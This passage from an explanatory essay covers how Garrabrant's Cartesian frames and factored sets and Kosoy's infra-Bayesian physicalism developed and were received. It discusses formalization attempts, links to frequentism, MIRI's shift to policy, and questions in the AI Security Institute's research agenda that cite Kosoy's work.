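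Difficulty explains outsiders' silence better than it explains the authors' silence. Appel knew both theories, and Demski could argue with Kosoy about technical points. But anyone else who wanted to write a comparison would have had to learn two unfamiliar kinds of mathematics, one of which had no textbook.

This kind of work also normally attracted little discussion. Garrabrant published two posts on factored sets in August 2021, one on probability and one on applications, and a forum listing shows three comments on them in total. It shows only two comments in total on three posts by other people: a newsletter by Shah, some worked examples by Thomas Kehrenberg from March 2022, and a reformulation of the theory by Matthias Mayer from July 2023. Readers did upvote these posts, and Mayer's had 79 points. Since even sympathetic readers rarely commented, the absence of a comment from Kosoy is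 weak evidence of what she thought of the theory.

### Connections that other people made

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, developed generalised models, a framework for relating different models of the world. One of his posts treats generalised models as a category, and another shows how to regard Cartesian frames as generalised models.

Another reader set out to formalize Garrabrant's results in higher-order logic, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Some of Garrabrant's operations produce new frames whose options are the morphisms between two old ones, so the collection of frames has to be large enough to contain the results. But the reader's definition of a category required its objects to form a set, and no set can contain all frames. If one did, any subset of it could serve as some agent's options, so there would be at least as many frames as subsets, whereas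 by Cantor's theorem a set always has more subsets than members. The reader asked whether much would be lost by allowing only finite frames. Garrabrant thought not, as he had mostly imagined finite cases, but he added that infinite frames might be needed later for game theory, where a player can choose among infinitely many probabilities of making each move. A different reader encoded a small example in an automated theorem prover called Avalog and hoped that it could eventually check proofs about frames.

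Garrabrant and colleagues tried to reach philosophers by presenting frames as a tool for decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of knowledge and belief. Physicalism has had less outreach of this kind, though people have related infra-Bayesianism to older ideas about probability. One researcher suggested to Kosoy that it might be compatible with frequentism, which defines a probability as the limit of a frequency in repeated trials. Kosoy agreed, and argued that infra-Bayesianism could solve the problem frequentists face when a frequency never settles. If the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses drifts between 40 and 60 per cent forever, there is no limit to call the probability of heads, but an infra-Bayesian can use the whole range as the belief. Kosoy sees the theory as a synthesis of frequentism and Bayesianism, because it also keeps the Bayesian idea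 of a prior.

At least one reader counted the monotonicity principle in favour of physicalism. Puzzles in anthropics had already led the reader to suspect that an agent's "amount of existence" is a kind of basic currency, and the reader was encouraged that a formal theory led to a similar conclusion. The reader guessed that people sometimes prefer death to suffering because evolution gave them a crude but powerful drive to avoid certain kinds of pain, and that an ideal evolutionary process would not have produced this preference.

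None of these efforts connects the two theories with each other.

### The two programs since 2021

Garrabrant expected to carry much of the theory of frames over to factored sets. In a first attempt, which he described to Filan, a smaller agent is a subagent of a larger one if, given the larger agent's choice, the smaller agent's choice is orthogonal to the state of the world. A team member who influences the world only through the team's official decisions satisfies this condition. But the condition is symmetric between the smaller agent and the world, unlike the definition for frames, and Garrabrant thought something might have been lost. He also said he felt more confused about how to define an agent than he had before factored sets.

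The main later result of Garrabrant's program, the 2024 paper *Factored space models*, doesn't rebuild the theory of subagents. As of October 2026, no later paper is known to extend Cartesian frames themselves. Recent theoretical work on embedded agents has often gone back to AIXI, as in two 2025 papers on universal prediction and embeddedness.

MIRI, the institution that connected the two programs, also changed direction. Kosoy told Petillo that it had turned to outreach and policy because its leaders believed there was too little time left to develop the theory. She did not follow, because she thought that dangerous AI was probably still several decades away and that, even if regulation delayed it, someone would have to use the extra time to work out the foundations. She had begun her research in her spare time before MIRI funded it, and a later grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which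 finances work on existential risk, let her do it full time.

Physicalism has been more active recently, with the work on quantum mechanics and the conservative bridge transform. Aryal's 2026 paper applies the underlying worst-case rule to reinforcement learning. Physicalist Superimitation is still Kosoy's best guess about how to build an aligned AI.

In a discussion in 2025, another researcher doubted that this line of work could affect the AI systems that companies were building. He expected that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with large language models would be a change in how developers fine-tune those models, to make them generalize more cautiously, and that fewer of the theorems would apply to it. He also doubted that learning results for environments without traps had anything to do with making such a model safe. Kosoy replied that she did not usually consider safer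 language-model agents a viable route to alignment. She wanted a theory of agents first, comparable to information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems. She declined to discuss rough practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought the information could be dangerous. She also thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained, and doubted that any method could do much good within two years.

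Kosoy's approach has attracted some institutional interest. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites her work from 2022 and 2023 in an open question. The problem is to find a prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets a computer find the best plan and calculate the expected regret in a reasonable amount of time. A solution could also help physicalism, which lacks a practical simplicity prior, although the question does not mention physicalism. Another open problem is to find a procedure, with a performance guarantee, by which agents that can run programs internally learn how those programs behave. This is close to Kosoy's idea of an agent that learns mathematics from a computer. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on either question. The citation does not show that AISI has funded Kosoy's research.
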